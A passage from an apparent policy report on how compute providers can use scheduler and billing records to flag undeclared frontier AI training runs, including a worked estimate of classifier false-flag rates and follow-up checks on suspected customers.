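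Scheduler records are most useful for filtering by size. Billing records are harder to falsify and should be checked first, but they can only narrow the search to a customer. Scheduler records can narrow it to particular jobs, using only node counts and times. Errors also do less harm at this stage, because a size threshold set too low only adds some names to a list, and being listed is not an accusation.

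The records can also help test a customer's declaration. If a customer says that 2,048 nodes are answering users' requests, but the records show all of them stopping together five times a day, the declaration is hard to believe.

Declarations make the automated check harder in one respect. Suppose that, among the 200 largest jobs in the earlier example, developers truthfully declare 18 of the 20 frontier runs. The classifier then has to find the other two among the remaining 182 jobs. At the same error rates, it would produce about two correct flags and nine false ones, so about 17% of the flags would be correct. The developers of those two runs would also have a reason to disguise them, which would probably lower the detection rate.

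That leaves about 11 customers to investigate. A provider could compare their job records with network traffic and power use, or ask the customers to show their training logs under a confidentiality agreement.
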